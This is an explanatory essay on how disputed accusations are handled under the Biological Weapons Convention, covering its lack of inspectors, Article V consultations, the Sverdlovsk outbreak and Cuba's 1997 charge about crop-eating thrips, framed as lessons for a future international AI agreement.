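# Disputed accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and how an AI agreement would withstand propaganda charges

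## What the convention bans and why it has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty, in force since 1975, in which 189 states have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological and toxin weapons. Members have twice used the treaty's formal procedures to accuse another member of breaking it. In 1997 Cuba alleged that a US aircraft had released crop-eating insects over the island, and the members met to consider the allegation. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States and Ukraine were running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, and took the matter first to a meeting of the members and then to the UN Security Council. Neither case ended in an agreed finding, and the treaty has no inspectors who could have investigated.

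An international agreement on AI would probably attract similar charges. A government could accuse a rival of secretly training a forbidden AI model, just as it can accuse one of secretly making biological weapons, whether or not it believes the accusation. The BWC's history shows how such disputes unfold when nobody has the job of settling them.

### A ban that turns on purpose

Under Article I, each state party (a state bound by the treaty) agrees never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents (such as bacteria and viruses) or toxins (poisons that some organisms make) of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile ends. It doesn't list forbidden germs, but sets what the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov calls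 a "type/quantity/purpose" criterion in his introductory note to the treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2021). Whether a state may hold an agent depends mostly on the purpose.

A laboratory can legally grow a small amount of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but its government is in breach if the laboratory grows the same strain by the tonne with no vaccine, drug or protective equipment to explain the quantity. A visitor might see the same freezers and the same culture in either case. Quantity helps distinguish the two at the extremes, but a small stock could be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with it.

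The drafters had good reason to ban hostile purposes instead of listing germs, since a list would have gone out of date and the ban also covers organisms that nobody had thought of in 1972. But this makes accusations harder to judge. Almost any country with a public health service keeps dangerous microbes somewhere, so an accuser can usually point to something real. An innocent state cannot clear itself by showing that it has no such microbes, because it is allowed to have them.

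Research makes this harder still, because Article I does not name it. The ban starts at development, so a state may study how a disease spreads in order to defend against it. If taken further, that study at some point becomes work on a weapon, but the treaty does not define that point. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study by King's College London biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a growing "grey zone" of activity between legitimate defence and prohibited offence, on which governments' perceptions differ sharply.

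The article also does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited their use in war, though several states had joined it while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. The BWC's parties did not expressly agree until 1996 that using a biological weapon in any circumstances also violates the BWC. Cuba brought its charge that a biological weapon had been used the following year.

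### Parties, depositaries and yearly reports

The convention's 189 parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed it but not ratified it. Israel is one of four states that have neither signed nor ratified it.

Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States are the treaty's three depositaries, which keep its records and receive requests made under it. Tuzmukhamedov attributes the unusual number to the diplomacy of the time, when some governments did not recognise others and not every state belonged to the UN; a choice of three capitals let more states join without a quarrel over status. The arrangement has proved awkward, because the United States was accused in both formal cases and Russia was the accuser in one.

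The treaty has only fifteen articles. The parties review how it is working and agree on how to apply its articles at review conferences, which normally meet every five years. The 1996 agreement on use came from one of these conferences. The most recent met in late 2022, and the next is due in 2027. Decisions need consensus, meaning that nobody objects, so a single government can block one, even on a very small matter. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the parties could not agree on the programme of work or the rules of procedure for their annual meeting that December.

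In 1986 the second review conference introduced the nearest thing the treaty has to routine disclosure. Each party is to send in a yearly report, by 15 April, on the previous calendar year. Diplomats call these reports confidence-building measures. The forms ask for:

- research centres and laboratories, and national biological defence programmes;
- outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins;
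- steps to encourage publication of relevant research;
- laws and regulations;
- past offensive and defensive programmes;
- vaccine factories.

Many parties do not send them. *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, a study of the system, found that no more than half of the parties reported in any year before 2021, and that governments still disagree about whether the reports are required or only encouraged by the conference. In 2022, 99 of 184 parties reported. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily accounts of the treaty's meetings, gives 106 for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024 in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological…* (2025), a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN office that serves the parties, gives 108 by 12 September 2025, or 57 per cent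 of the membership.

The reports have bigger problems than participation. Nobody checks them, no treaty body has the task of compiling or summarising them, and many are open only to other governments. Guthrie notes broad agreement that they contain too little detail to show whether a party is complying, but the 1986 conference designed them to reduce suspicion, not to test whether it was justified. Whether they do even that depends on what each government chooses to include.

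In September 2001 the *New York Times* described three secret US programmes, one of which, Clear Vision, aimed to build a working biological cluster munition. The United States had omitted all three from its yearly reports. The Bush administration argued that the work was defensive and therefore lawful. Several international lawyers replied that the ban on munitions makes no exception for defence. The two sides agreed on much of what had been built but disagreed about what Article I allows, and the treaty provided no way to get a ruling.

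Russia has since proposed another form covering military biomedical work that one party carries out on another's territory, a subject close to that of its 2022 charge.

### Why nobody inspects

Verification means checking, by inspection or measurement, whether a state keeps its obligations. Other arms treaties of the period included some verification. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Soviet Union and the United States watched each other's missiles with satellites and radar. The drafters of the BWC knowingly left verification out.

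The convention has no inspectors partly for technical reasons. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check the result against a country's records. Measuring quantities of bacteria is of little use, because a government can destroy its stock and regrow it from a single vial within days. The equipment is also ordinary, and NTI, a US organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons. The British government, which first proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, told negotiators in 1968 that verification in the usual sense was impossible and that a fully effective system was "beyond the wit of man to devise".

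Britain still wanted some form of investigation. Its 1969 draft would have sent complaints that someone had used biological weapons to the UN Secretary-General, who was to investigate and report to the Security Council. The Soviet Union and the United States removed this step. The identical texts they tabled in August 1971 sent complaints straight to the Council, where either of them could block an inquiry into itself or an ally. The technical difficulty explains why the treaty has no inspectors, but leaving out an investigator was a political choice that suited the states with the most to hide or protect.

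The bargain quickly produced a complete ban but no means of enforcing it. The lack of enforcement may have seemed a minor loss to the United States, which had given up its own offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, secretly enlarged its programme at about the time it signed. In its yearly report in 1992, Russia acknowledged that Soviet work had broken the treaty. The UNIDIR study dates the violations from 1975, the year the treaty took effect, to 1991.

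Suspicion of the Soviet Union, and then of Iraq, revived interest in verification. In 1991 the third review conference set up a group of government experts, VEREX, to examine verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The experts assessed 21 possible on-site and off-site measures. They concluded that no single measure could verify compliance, that some combinations could, and that the measures would be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence. Both supporters and sceptics of verification could cite these findings.

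From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol, an additional binding agreement that would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors. Many negotiators modelled it on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and has such an organisation. The protocol's main elements were compulsory declarations, routine visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. Several governments held practice inspections at vaccine plants and defence laboratories to show that inspections could work. Similar trials had helped the chemical negotiators to agree, but these seem to have changed nobody's mind. By the end of 1999 the draft was 310 pages long, with much of it in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording.

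In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed his own compromise text. The United States rejected it that July, and the whole approach behind it. US officials argued that methods borrowed from arms control did not suit biology and that the protocol would not improve compliance. They also said it would harm US biological defence, the pharmaceutical industry and export controls.

These objections can both be true. Inspectors could miss a cheat who hides the relevant room, yet learn enough to damage an honest drug company that opens it. The US position was less persuasive on the harder question of whether a weak inspectorate would still have been better than none, at least for the kind of case that Cuba had already brought and Russia would bring later. An outside team might be unable to prove that a country has no weapons programme anywhere, but still be able to report what it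 found in one named laboratory.

The talks ended without agreement even on a report of their proceedings. Some governments that had themselves worked for a weak text took the opportunity to blame only Washington.

Nothing has replaced the protocol. The BWC has no organisation like the one that serves the chemical treaty, only an Implementation Support Unit, which the parties voted in 2022 to enlarge from three staff members to four. At the same conference they created a working group with verification on its agenda for the first time in two decades. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie's account of the group's August 2026 session, reports that delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of its draft report, formally or informally. The remainder includes difficult points, such as whether any future verification arrangement could be "legally binding", a phrase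 the United States has questioned. Even if delegations agree on the full report at the last scheduled session, on 7–11 December 2026, this would not create an inspectorate, because the draft passes verification on to a further working group.

### What a suspicious party can do instead

Four articles have to do the work that inspectors might have done, or bear on it. In the summary that the UN's disarmament office gives in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, they come to this:

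- **Article V:** parties undertake to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty.
- **Article VI:** a party may ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach, and all parties undertake to cooperate with an investigation that the Council starts.
- **Article VII:** parties undertake to assist a party that a violation has exposed to danger.
- **Article X:** parties undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and have a right to take part in that exchange.

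Article V is the less confrontational route, and review conferences have since interpreted it as giving parties the right to call a formal consultative meeting of all the parties. Article VII applies only if the Security Council decides that a violation has put a party in danger. Article X encourages exchanges such as one country helping another's laboratories. Such help can lead to accusations, as in 2022, when Russia complained about US support for laboratories in Ukraine.

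The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that serve two-year terms. Nine of the fifteen must vote in favour to order an investigation, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against. An abstention by a permanent member does not block the decision. All three depositaries hold a veto.

The veto rule discouraged complaints long before one came to a vote. In 1979, people began dying of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, while Britain and the United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant. They raised the matter with Moscow, but no country lodged an Article VI complaint, probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation, according to the UNIDIR study. Russian President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that military work had caused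 the outbreak.

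## How a formal consultative meeting works

Article V gave Britain and the United States a way to raise Sverdlovsk without facing a veto, because it does not mention the Security Council. It requires the parties to consult and cooperate, and also lets them use "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations". It does not provide for a meeting, deadline or chair, or assign anyone to decide who is right.

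### A duty borrowed from the seabed

Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces some of this wording to the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor. Under that treaty, a party may verify compliance using its own means, with another party's help, or through UN procedures. The BWC's drafters kept the UN procedures but dropped the word "verification" and a party's right to check compliance itself.

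That right would probably have been less useful in biology anyway. A state with a suitable vessel can examine the floor of the open ocean, but a laboratory is on a state's territory, and a foreign government's "own means" of seeing inside it are mostly espionage.

The Article V duty to consult is broader than a duty to check compliance. A government can raise "any problems" over the treaty's objective or application, such as a disagreement about what a word in the treaty means or an odd entry in a yearly report, without accusing anyone of a breach. This makes it easy for both honest and dishonest governments to start a consultation. A complaint to the Security Council under Article VI should include "all possible evidence" of a breach, but a government can invoke Article V with only a list of questions.

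### What the review conferences added

The parties built a procedure on Article V through the final declarations they adopted by consensus at their review conferences in 1980, 1986 and 1991 (Pearson and Sims, 2005, *Preparing for the BTWC Sixth Review Conference in 2006*). They have never amended the article itself. The declarations carry political authority, but a government that ignored one would not clearly be breaking the treaty.

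In 1980 Sweden proposed a consultative committee, so that a suspicion would not have to go first to the Security Council. The Soviet Union opposed a committee of experts, according to *The International Settlement of Disputes in the Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), a law thesis written in collaboration with the treaty's support unit. The parties agreed to a weaker arrangement, in which any of them could request a consultative meeting. Their declaration, quoted in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Consideration of the full range of approaches and options* (2018), said the meeting would be "open to all States Parties" and held "at expert level". Governments have to assemble each meeting from nothing, whereas a committee could have built up experience from one case to the next.

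The 1986 conference allowed those attending the meeting to consider any problem under the treaty, suggest ways to clarify "any matter considered ambiguous or unresolved", call on technical experts, and start procedures elsewhere in the UN. Each party also gained a right to request specialised assistance. James Revill, an arms control researcher, notes in UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) that such a request does not risk a Security Council veto. But the accused state may still be free to turn away those sent to assist. Marie Chevrier, a scholar quoted in the thesis, reads the declarations of 1980 and 1986 as creating an expectation, but not an obligation, that states will cooperate with an investigation.

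In 1991 the parties added a timetable, a decision rule and a way of paying for meetings. The BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) notes that nobody had yet used these provisions. It also recalls that each party had agreed to give a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach.

### From the request to the report

A government that suspects another of a violation may first raise the matter privately, through a diplomatic note or talks, and neither side has to tell the other parties to the convention what was said. It can also skip this step and go straight to a meeting of all the parties.

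A state party requests a meeting by writing to at least one of the three depositaries, which inform all the parties. Having three has been useful. Cuba sent its request to Moscow, so it did not need to go through Washington, and Russia, itself a depositary, sent its own to London.

The depositaries then have 30 days from receiving the request to hold an informal meeting about the arrangements, and 60 days to open the formal one. In 2022 they narrowly met both deadlines. UNODA (2022) dates Russia's request to 29 June and the informal meeting to 27 July, 28 days later. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, day 58, with a brief procedural session without interpreters. Delegates began substantive discussions on 5 September, day 68.

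These deadlines apply to the organisers, but they do not require anybody to collect a sample or let a visitor into a laboratory while the evidence is fresh. There is also no deadline for finishing, and the process that Cuba began in 1997 took six months.

The parties have also never agreed on a rule for who chairs the meeting. They belong to three regional groups (Eastern European, Western, and non-aligned and other states) and have no system for rotating the chair of a meeting called at two months' notice. Both times, they chose the country that had presided over the previous review conference, Britain in 1997 and Hungary in 2022. Zanders, who spoke to officials about it, says this informal argument helped them avoid an impasse. Neither chair was obviously neutral. Britain is a close ally of the United States, which was accused in both cases, and Hungary belongs to the European Union, which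 was supporting Ukraine in the war. The non-aligned group has yet to hold the post and may claim it next time.

Vice-chairs can make up for some of this. The 1997 meeting had six, from countries as far apart politically as Canada, Iran and Russia, and Revill thinks their involvement helped make the process legitimate.

The parties have held both formal consultative meetings in private. The accuser presents its case, the accused replies, each may add to its statement, and then other governments comment. The parties can extend the process, as they did in 1997 by inviting written observations after the meeting. But no independent person has to test the documents either side brings.

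Specialised assistance could fill that gap, but no party has ever requested it, and Revill writes that any request would leave the parties in "uncharted territory". Revill suggests that the UN's food and agriculture agency or the World Meteorological Organization might have helped with Cuba's charge. It is less clear who could help with a charge about work inside a laboratory. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate under a separate mechanism, but only when somebody alleges that a chemical or biological weapon has been used.

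The states that attend share the costs in proportion to their UN contributions, adjusted for states that stay away. If the attending states together pay 80 per cent of the UN's budget, a state that pays 4 per cent of that budget would pay 5 per cent of the meeting's costs. The accused state also pays if it attends. UNIDIR lists finance among the practical obstacles, since the UN now wants the money before any meeting and states don't budget for accusations.

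The parties end the meeting by adopting a report. In the first of the two that exist, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997), they noted that the consultation was "fully in conformity" with what they had agreed in 1991 about Article V. They repeated this almost word for word in the second, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022). The accuser and the accused could both accept that they had followed the procedure, but they did not agree in either report on whether the charge was true.

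### Consensus and the two-thirds vote

In practice consensus applies here too, so the accuser and the accused can each block a finding. Zanders thinks more time and better science would not have changed the outcome in 1997, because Cuba and the United States would both have had to accept the conclusion.

The written rules are more permissive. In 1991 the parties tied consultative meetings to rule 28 of the review conferences' rules of procedure, and in 2022 they agreed to follow the rules of the 2016 review conference with any necessary changes. As set out in the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, rule 28 works like this:

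- A simple majority of those voting decides questions of procedure.
- On questions of substance, delegates must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may not vote until they have exhausted those efforts.
- If a question of substance does come up for a vote, the president defers it for 48 hours and tries to broker an agreement.
- If that fails, the conference votes. A decision needs two-thirds of those voting, and this two-thirds must include at least half the participating states plus one, or the nearest whole number above half.

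Abstentions do not count as votes. With 89 parties taking part, as in 2022, a finding would have needed 60 votes if no party had abstained, and at least 45 however many did. No state could have blocked a finding alone, but governments that preferred to stay out of the dispute could have blocked one together by abstaining, because with enough abstentions neither side would have reached 45 votes.

The voting rule is old and almost unused. Sims (2002) found in *Return to Geneva* that the parties had not changed it since they prepared for their 1980 conference, when they adapted the rules of the review conferences for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Seabed Treaty. They agreed their first four final declarations without a vote. The consultative meetings seem not to have voted either, since neither report records a vote. In 2022 the parties stated that they had reached no consensus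 on the outcome, then adopted the report by consensus. They kept no summary records that year, so a delegation could have suggested a vote and dropped the idea without any public record. It would have had to act quickly, because other governments gave their views on 7 September and the meeting closed on 9 September, which left just enough time for the 48-hour delay.

Sims writes that diplomats are reluctant to vote because they see a vote as divisive and as an admission of failure. Some also fear that it would encourage voting at the nuclear treaty's conferences, which have an equivalent rule. He still preferred a vote, as a last resort, to letting one government stop a review conference from adopting any declaration.

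That argument is weaker for accusations, because a vote can settle what a conference wishes to declare but not whether a laboratory made a weapon. Without inspectors' findings, many governments would vote according to whom they trusted or whom they could risk offending. Such a vote might go against an innocent state, or clear a guilty one that had enough allies.

### Goldblat's objection

In 1972, three years before the treaty took effect, the international law expert Jozef Goldblat called direct consultation "redundant when a problem arises between friendly nations", in a passage that Zanders quotes. Friendly nations would talk without a treaty article. Goldblat called consultation "inoperative" when countries at war accused each other, or when states would not cooperate for some other reason. Enemies would have no reason to believe the answers they got.

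Goldblat expected little from the UN procedures either. He argued that the phrase in Article V could not refer to the Security Council, because any UN member could already bring a threat to peace before it and Articles VI and VII gave it a separate role. (Revill thinks the phrase could be read to include the Council.) Other parts of the UN, including the Secretary-General, would need specific mandates before they could act. The right to request assistance, which came 14 years later, only partly meets this objection, because the parties have given nobody a clear mandate to provide that assistance except where somebody alleges use.

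His division of governments into friends and enemies is perhaps too simple. Many are neither, and a consultation could clear up an honest misunderstanding between two of them. At a formal meeting, dozens of other governments also hear both sides and can judge for themselves. This can help a state that has done nothing wrong, even though its accuser may never accept the reply.

A more ambitious reply is that a meeting can manage a conflict even when it cannot establish the facts. Revill counts the 1997 case as a procedural success because both governments stated their positions and neither then took the matter further. Each could keep its own version of events without escalating. But this works only if the accuser is willing to stop. Before the 2022 meeting, Revill warned that it might just as easily drag on and raise tension. It ended without agreement, and Russia took its accusation to the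 Security Council.

### The test of Sverdlovsk

The suspicion was correct in the Sverdlovsk case, which makes it a hard test for both Goldblat and his critics. The anthrax outbreak of 1979 killed more than sixty people. The United States raised it with Moscow in March 1980, while the first review conference was meeting in Geneva. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the rest of its existence.

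Goldblat's objection fits these events well. The two governments consulted, as Article V requires, and the accused government gave a specific answer, of the kind the parties later said they owed each other. The answer was false, but the United States could not show this conclusively without access to the city, its patients and the military site, and Article V gave it no right to that access.

A formal meeting might have worked a little better. The parties created the right to request one that same month, but the United States never used it over Sverdlovsk. If it had, doctors from other countries could have asked for medical records and tissue samples in front of the other parties. A refusal would have been awkward for Moscow but no worse, because the Soviet Union could have blocked any conclusion drawn from the missing samples.

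The record on managing the conflict is mixed. The dispute did not destroy the treaty, and the parties, including the Soviet Union, went on to agree the declarations of 1986 and 1991, but the Soviet weapons programme continued throughout those years. Keeping a dispute calm is useful when the accused state is innocent, but it also gives a guilty state time, and the parties cannot tell which case they face if the meeting cannot establish facts.

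Yeltsin made the admission in 1992, thirteen years after the deaths. It gave the United States the answer it had asked for in 1980, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a new government had taken over.

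## Cuba's 1997 charge that a US aircraft released crop pests

In 1997 Cuba alleged that a US government aeroplane had dropped *Thrips palmi*, a crop pest about a millimetre long, over Cuban farms. It was the first accusation to reach a formal consultative meeting. The United States had never taken its suspicions about Sverdlovsk to one.

### The flight and the infestation

On 21 October 1996, a Cuban airliner was flying at 9,000 feet over Matanzas province, in western Cuba. At 10:08 a.m. its crew saw a single-engined aeroplane about 1,000 feet above them, flying south and apparently spraying something in about seven bursts. The airliner's pilot reported a white or greyish mist to air traffic control. The controller radioed the other pilot to ask whether he had a technical problem, and he said no.

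The aeroplane was an S2R, a crop-spraying plane that the US State Department used to destroy drug crops. It was flying from Patrick Air Force Base in Florida to Colombia via Grand Cayman, along an air corridor Cuba had cleared it to use. Cuba gave its account in a report to the UN Secretary-General, *Note verbale dated 28 April 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (United Nations, 1997), which Moeller forwarded to an internet mailing list (*ECON*, 1997). The United States did not deny that its aeroplane was there or that something came out of it.

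Cuba waited two months to complain about the spraying. On 18 December the authorities in Matanzas found thrips on potato plants at the Lenin State Horticultural Farm. On 26 December the foreign ministry sent a note to the US Interests Section in Havana, which did the work of an embassy, asking it to explain the flight. Cuba's quarantine laboratory did not identify the insect until 14 February, seven weeks after the ministry asked about the flight. Because of the two-month delay, Cuba missed the chance to look for residue under the flight path while any was fresh.

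The US reply reached the foreign ministry on 12 February. (Zanders dates the note itself to 2 February in an article for *CBRNe World*, also on his website, The Trench (2022).) The United States said its pilot had seen the airliner below him and, not certain that its crew had seen him, had used his smoke generator to mark his position. It said the smoke had vanished and he had released no liquid.

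At the end of March, Cuba told the UN Secretary-General and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) about the pest and asked the FAO for help fighting it. It sent its report to the Secretary-General on 28 April, and in early May the US State Department called the accusation "deliberate disinformation". On 13 May Cuba repeated its charge before the UN Disarmament Commission, which took no action. Cuba sent the Secretary-General a second, more technical letter in late June, and on 30 June it asked Russia to convene a formal consultative meeting.

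### Smoke or spray

Both governments agreed that the aeroplane had released something visible, so they argued largely about its equipment. *Cuba accuses US of invasion* (Davison, 1997) reported the explanation of John Dinger, a State Department spokesman, that on long flights the spraying system did not operate and the herbicide tanks carried fuel. He added that crews loaded herbicide only in Colombia. If this was true, the pilot could not have sprayed anything.

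Cuba's UN ambassador replied to these points one by one in *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997). He argued that no international aviation rule provided for marking a position with smoke. The S2R was flying under instrument rules, which made the air traffic controller responsible for keeping aircraft apart, yet its pilot neither told the controller that an airliner worried him nor reported the encounter after landing. The aviation reference books that Cuba consulted did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on the S2R. The airliner's pilot, who had flown crop sprayers, was sure he had not seen smoke.

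These objections make the American account look odd, but they do not show that it was false. Pilots sometimes do things that no regulation provides for, and aircraft can carry non-standard equipment. The State Department said that all its small aircraft of this type had smoke generators. An inspector with access to the aircraft could have checked whether it had one.

The letter's argument about fuel was more careful and in places worked against Cuba. The S2R's main tanks held 863 litres, enough for about six and a half hours. The trip to Grand Cayman took about five and a half, so Rodríguez Parrilla concluded that the pilot did not need to put fuel in the herbicide tank. But that left about an hour's reserve, and a pilot crossing open sea on one engine might well have wanted more. The letter also noted that the Americans had described the trip to the Cuban authorities as a ferry flight, which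 meant that the herbicide tank was empty, but an empty tank could not have held insects either. The ambassador then suggested that a crew could have filled the tank partly with fuel and partly with another substance. This was possible, but Cuba had no evidence for it.

### What the insect's biology can show

Cuba's biological case depended on dates and places. Its specialists judged from the number of insects on the Lenin farm that three or four generations had bred there before 18 December. A generation takes 15 to 21 days, so Cuba concluded that the infestation had begun around 21 October, the day of the flight.

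The calculation doesn't justify such precision. Three short generations take 45 days and four long ones take 84, so on Cuba's own figures the insects could have arrived at any time between about 25 September and 3 November. The flight falls within this period, but other flights, cargoes or winds during those nearly six weeks could also have brought the insects. Farm workers sowed the potatoes about 20 days after the flight and only 38 days before the discovery, so the insects must have lived on something else first. This is quite possible, since the species feeds on weeds and almost any crop, but it weakens the evidence linking the aeroplane to that field.

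Cuba also argued that the infested area lay where the aeroplane had flown. It drew a zone of greatest risk extending 15 to 20 km west and 20 to 25 km east of the air corridor, and found that the outbreaks matched it. But Cuba drew this zone after it knew where the insects were, and also counted the rest of Matanzas as a probable infected area, which weakens the match as evidence. The densest population was on one farm. Insects dropped from around 10,000 feet would probably have landed thinly over a much wider area, though the survivors could then have multiplied wherever they found a good crop. Infested seedlings or soil delivered to the farm would explain the pattern at least as well.

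*Further details on Thrips palmi in Cuba* (1997), published by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), reports that the insect had infested about 9,000 hectares of crops by the middle of 1997. About 6,000 of them were in Havana province, next to Matanzas. EPPO dates the first finding to March 1997, probably because Cuba notified the FAO that month. The earlier December date, on which all the counting of generations depends, comes from Cuba alone.

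Cuba seems to have thought its strongest argument was geographical. *Thrips palmi* comes from Asia and had already reached Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica. Cuba argued that if the pest had spread naturally, it would have appeared first in the east of the island, nearest those countries. Instead it appeared more than 600 km away.

But Cuba left out Florida, where growers had found heavy infestations around Homestead, south of Miami, in February 1991 (EPPO, *First record of Thrips palmi in Florida (USA)*, 1991). Homestead is less than 300 km from the Matanzas coast, far closer than Haiti is. Experts in Florida already doubted that they could eradicate the insect and expected it to spread further. Its arrival in western Cuba five years later was not especially surprising.

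The insect could have reached Cuba in several ways. *Abundance of Adventive Thrips palmi*, a study of the pest in Florida, notes that females lay their eggs inside leaf tissue, where a customs inspector would struggle to see them. US inspectors had found the species on vegetables from the Dominican Republic, according to EPPO's *Thrips palmi in Caribbean* (1989). American newspapers suggested that wind had carried it from Haiti, Jamaica or the Bahamas. Cuba accepted that the larvae travel by air, and argued that they were hardy enough to survive a drop from the aircraft's altitude. Larvae that hardy could probably have survived being carried by the wind as well.

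Cuba's evidence was therefore consistent with a deliberate release but did little to favor that explanation over an ordinary pest invasion. It still gave a conscientious official reason to want an explanation, because a hostile government's crop sprayer had released an unknown substance over a province where a crop pest new to the country then appeared.

### Why Cuba was ready to believe it

Cuba had other reasons to be suspicious of the United States and to doubt its denial in 1997. In the 1960s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plotted to poison Fidel Castro, and these plots later became public. Davison recalled that the US government had also denied planning to kill Castro with an exploding cigar, a plan that CIA agents later confirmed.

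This history makes the accusation understandable, but a plot to poison one man does not show that the same government would attack potatoes three decades later. The history had also led Cuban officials to blame the United States repeatedly since 1962 for outbreaks of disease among people, animals and crops, and each new claim found a receptive audience in Cuba. American officials privately called the thrips charge "baloney."

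After a reader wrote to the *Irish Times* about Cuba's charge, the US embassy in Dublin replied. Butler's *US Policy On Cuba* denied that the US had released the insects or had a policy of starving the Cuban people.

A government can use an accusation as propaganda and still believe it. Cuba later asked for an international investigation, which it would have had some reason to avoid if it knew the charge was false. But it may have expected the United States to refuse, so the request is only modest evidence that Cuba was sincere.

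### Whether insects count as weapons

The case also raised the legal question of whether an insect counts as a biological agent under the treaty, which lawyers had usually discussed in terms of microbes and toxins. Article I bans "microbial or other biological agents" held for hostile purposes but does not define a biological agent. Thrips are biological, but they harm a plant mainly by feeding on it rather than infecting it as a germ does.

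The treaty's drafting history can support either view of whether it covers insects. Britain's 1969 draft would have banned the use of biological weapons that caused death or disease "by infection or infestation", as Zanders notes in the article available from The Trench. That would have covered insects. The negotiators then dropped the ban on use, including the reference to infestation. Someone could argue that this left insects out, but the negotiators removed the whole passage for a different reason and kept the broad words "other biological agents".

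Cuba cited a 1996 report by the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, that listed *Thrips palmi* among the invertebrates the treaty could cover. The insect can also carry plant viruses, so some releases might count as spreading disease even under a narrow reading of the treaty. Cuba sent a paper on the insect to the group then negotiating a verification protocol, perhaps hoping to settle there whether the treaty covered it.

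The United States could have tried to stop the case by arguing that the treaty did not cover plant-eating insects, but it did not. The State Department apparently accepted that they were biological agents under the treaty, according to the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1997), a journal on chemical and biological weapons. A letter from the US embassy in Dublin denied releasing the insect "or any other biological agent", which treats thrips as one. Other governments had doubts but agreed to hear Cuba while leaving the legal question open. At the meeting, the US delegation said that the parties had not gathered to define the convention.

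Keeping insects within the ban was reasonable. Farmers release insects to control other pests, so a treaty could not sensibly forbid all releases. But the purpose test in Article I can, at least in principle, distinguish the peaceful release of a predator to protect a crop from the release of a pest to destroy one. The parties did not rule on the question in 1997, and a state accused of a similar act could still raise it.

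### Three days in Geneva

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997, chaired by Ambassador Ian Soutar of Britain. Contemporary accounts put attendance at 74 or 75 parties, but the meeting's report lists 81, along with Egypt, Myanmar and Syria, which had signed but not ratified the treaty.

Cuba and the United States had 30 minutes each to present their cases. Several delegations said the same day that the technical questions were too difficult for an immediate conclusion. Although the meeting officially lasted three days, all the argument seems to have taken place on the first. Zanders infers this from the surviving papers, including a UN memorandum on costs that shows no charge for a plenary session on 26 August, the second day. Soutar and the six vice-chairs met among themselves that afternoon, and on the third day they told the other delegations what they had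 discussed.

On the first day of the meeting, Cuba asked the parties to create a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that the facts and explanations it had already provided dispelled them. The meeting took no action on the request. In *Cuba / US Biological*, a Voice of America report, Schlein (1997) said that delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that point.

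The American objection was weak because Cuba disputed those facts and explanations, and a visit to the farms or the aircraft could have tested them. Donald Mahley, the head of the US delegation, told Schlein that nobody had challenged the information the delegation had presented, although Cuba had challenged much of it in writing two months earlier.

The delegations then disagreed about whether they had finished. Some thought the time had been too short to resolve everything. Others thought the parties had met their duty to consult simply by holding the meeting. As a compromise, the delegations invited any party to send written observations by 27 September, including comments from its own technical experts. Soutar and the vice-chairs would stay in office and report by the end of the year.

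Soutar told reporters that the meeting had verified that an aeroplane crossed Cuba on the date and at the time alleged, and that the country had a serious infestation. The parties had not been able to establish "a direct causal link" between the two. Cuba's deputy foreign minister, María de los Ángeles Flórez, said that her government was satisfied with how the meeting had handled its complaint.

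Some of the press reported that Cuba's charge had been dismissed, although the parties to the convention had not dismissed it. On 28 August the British farming magazine Farmers Weekly ran a short story headed *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997). The same story mentioned that Soutar was still waiting for written comments.

### The written answers and Soutar's letter

UNIDIR and the UN Library Geneva both say that 13 states sent observations. Zanders counts submissions from 12 states in the annex to Soutar's final letter, which also contained replies from Cuba and the United States. Twelve is probably right, since it comes from a description of the annex itself. The count of 13 could come from including one of the two replies.

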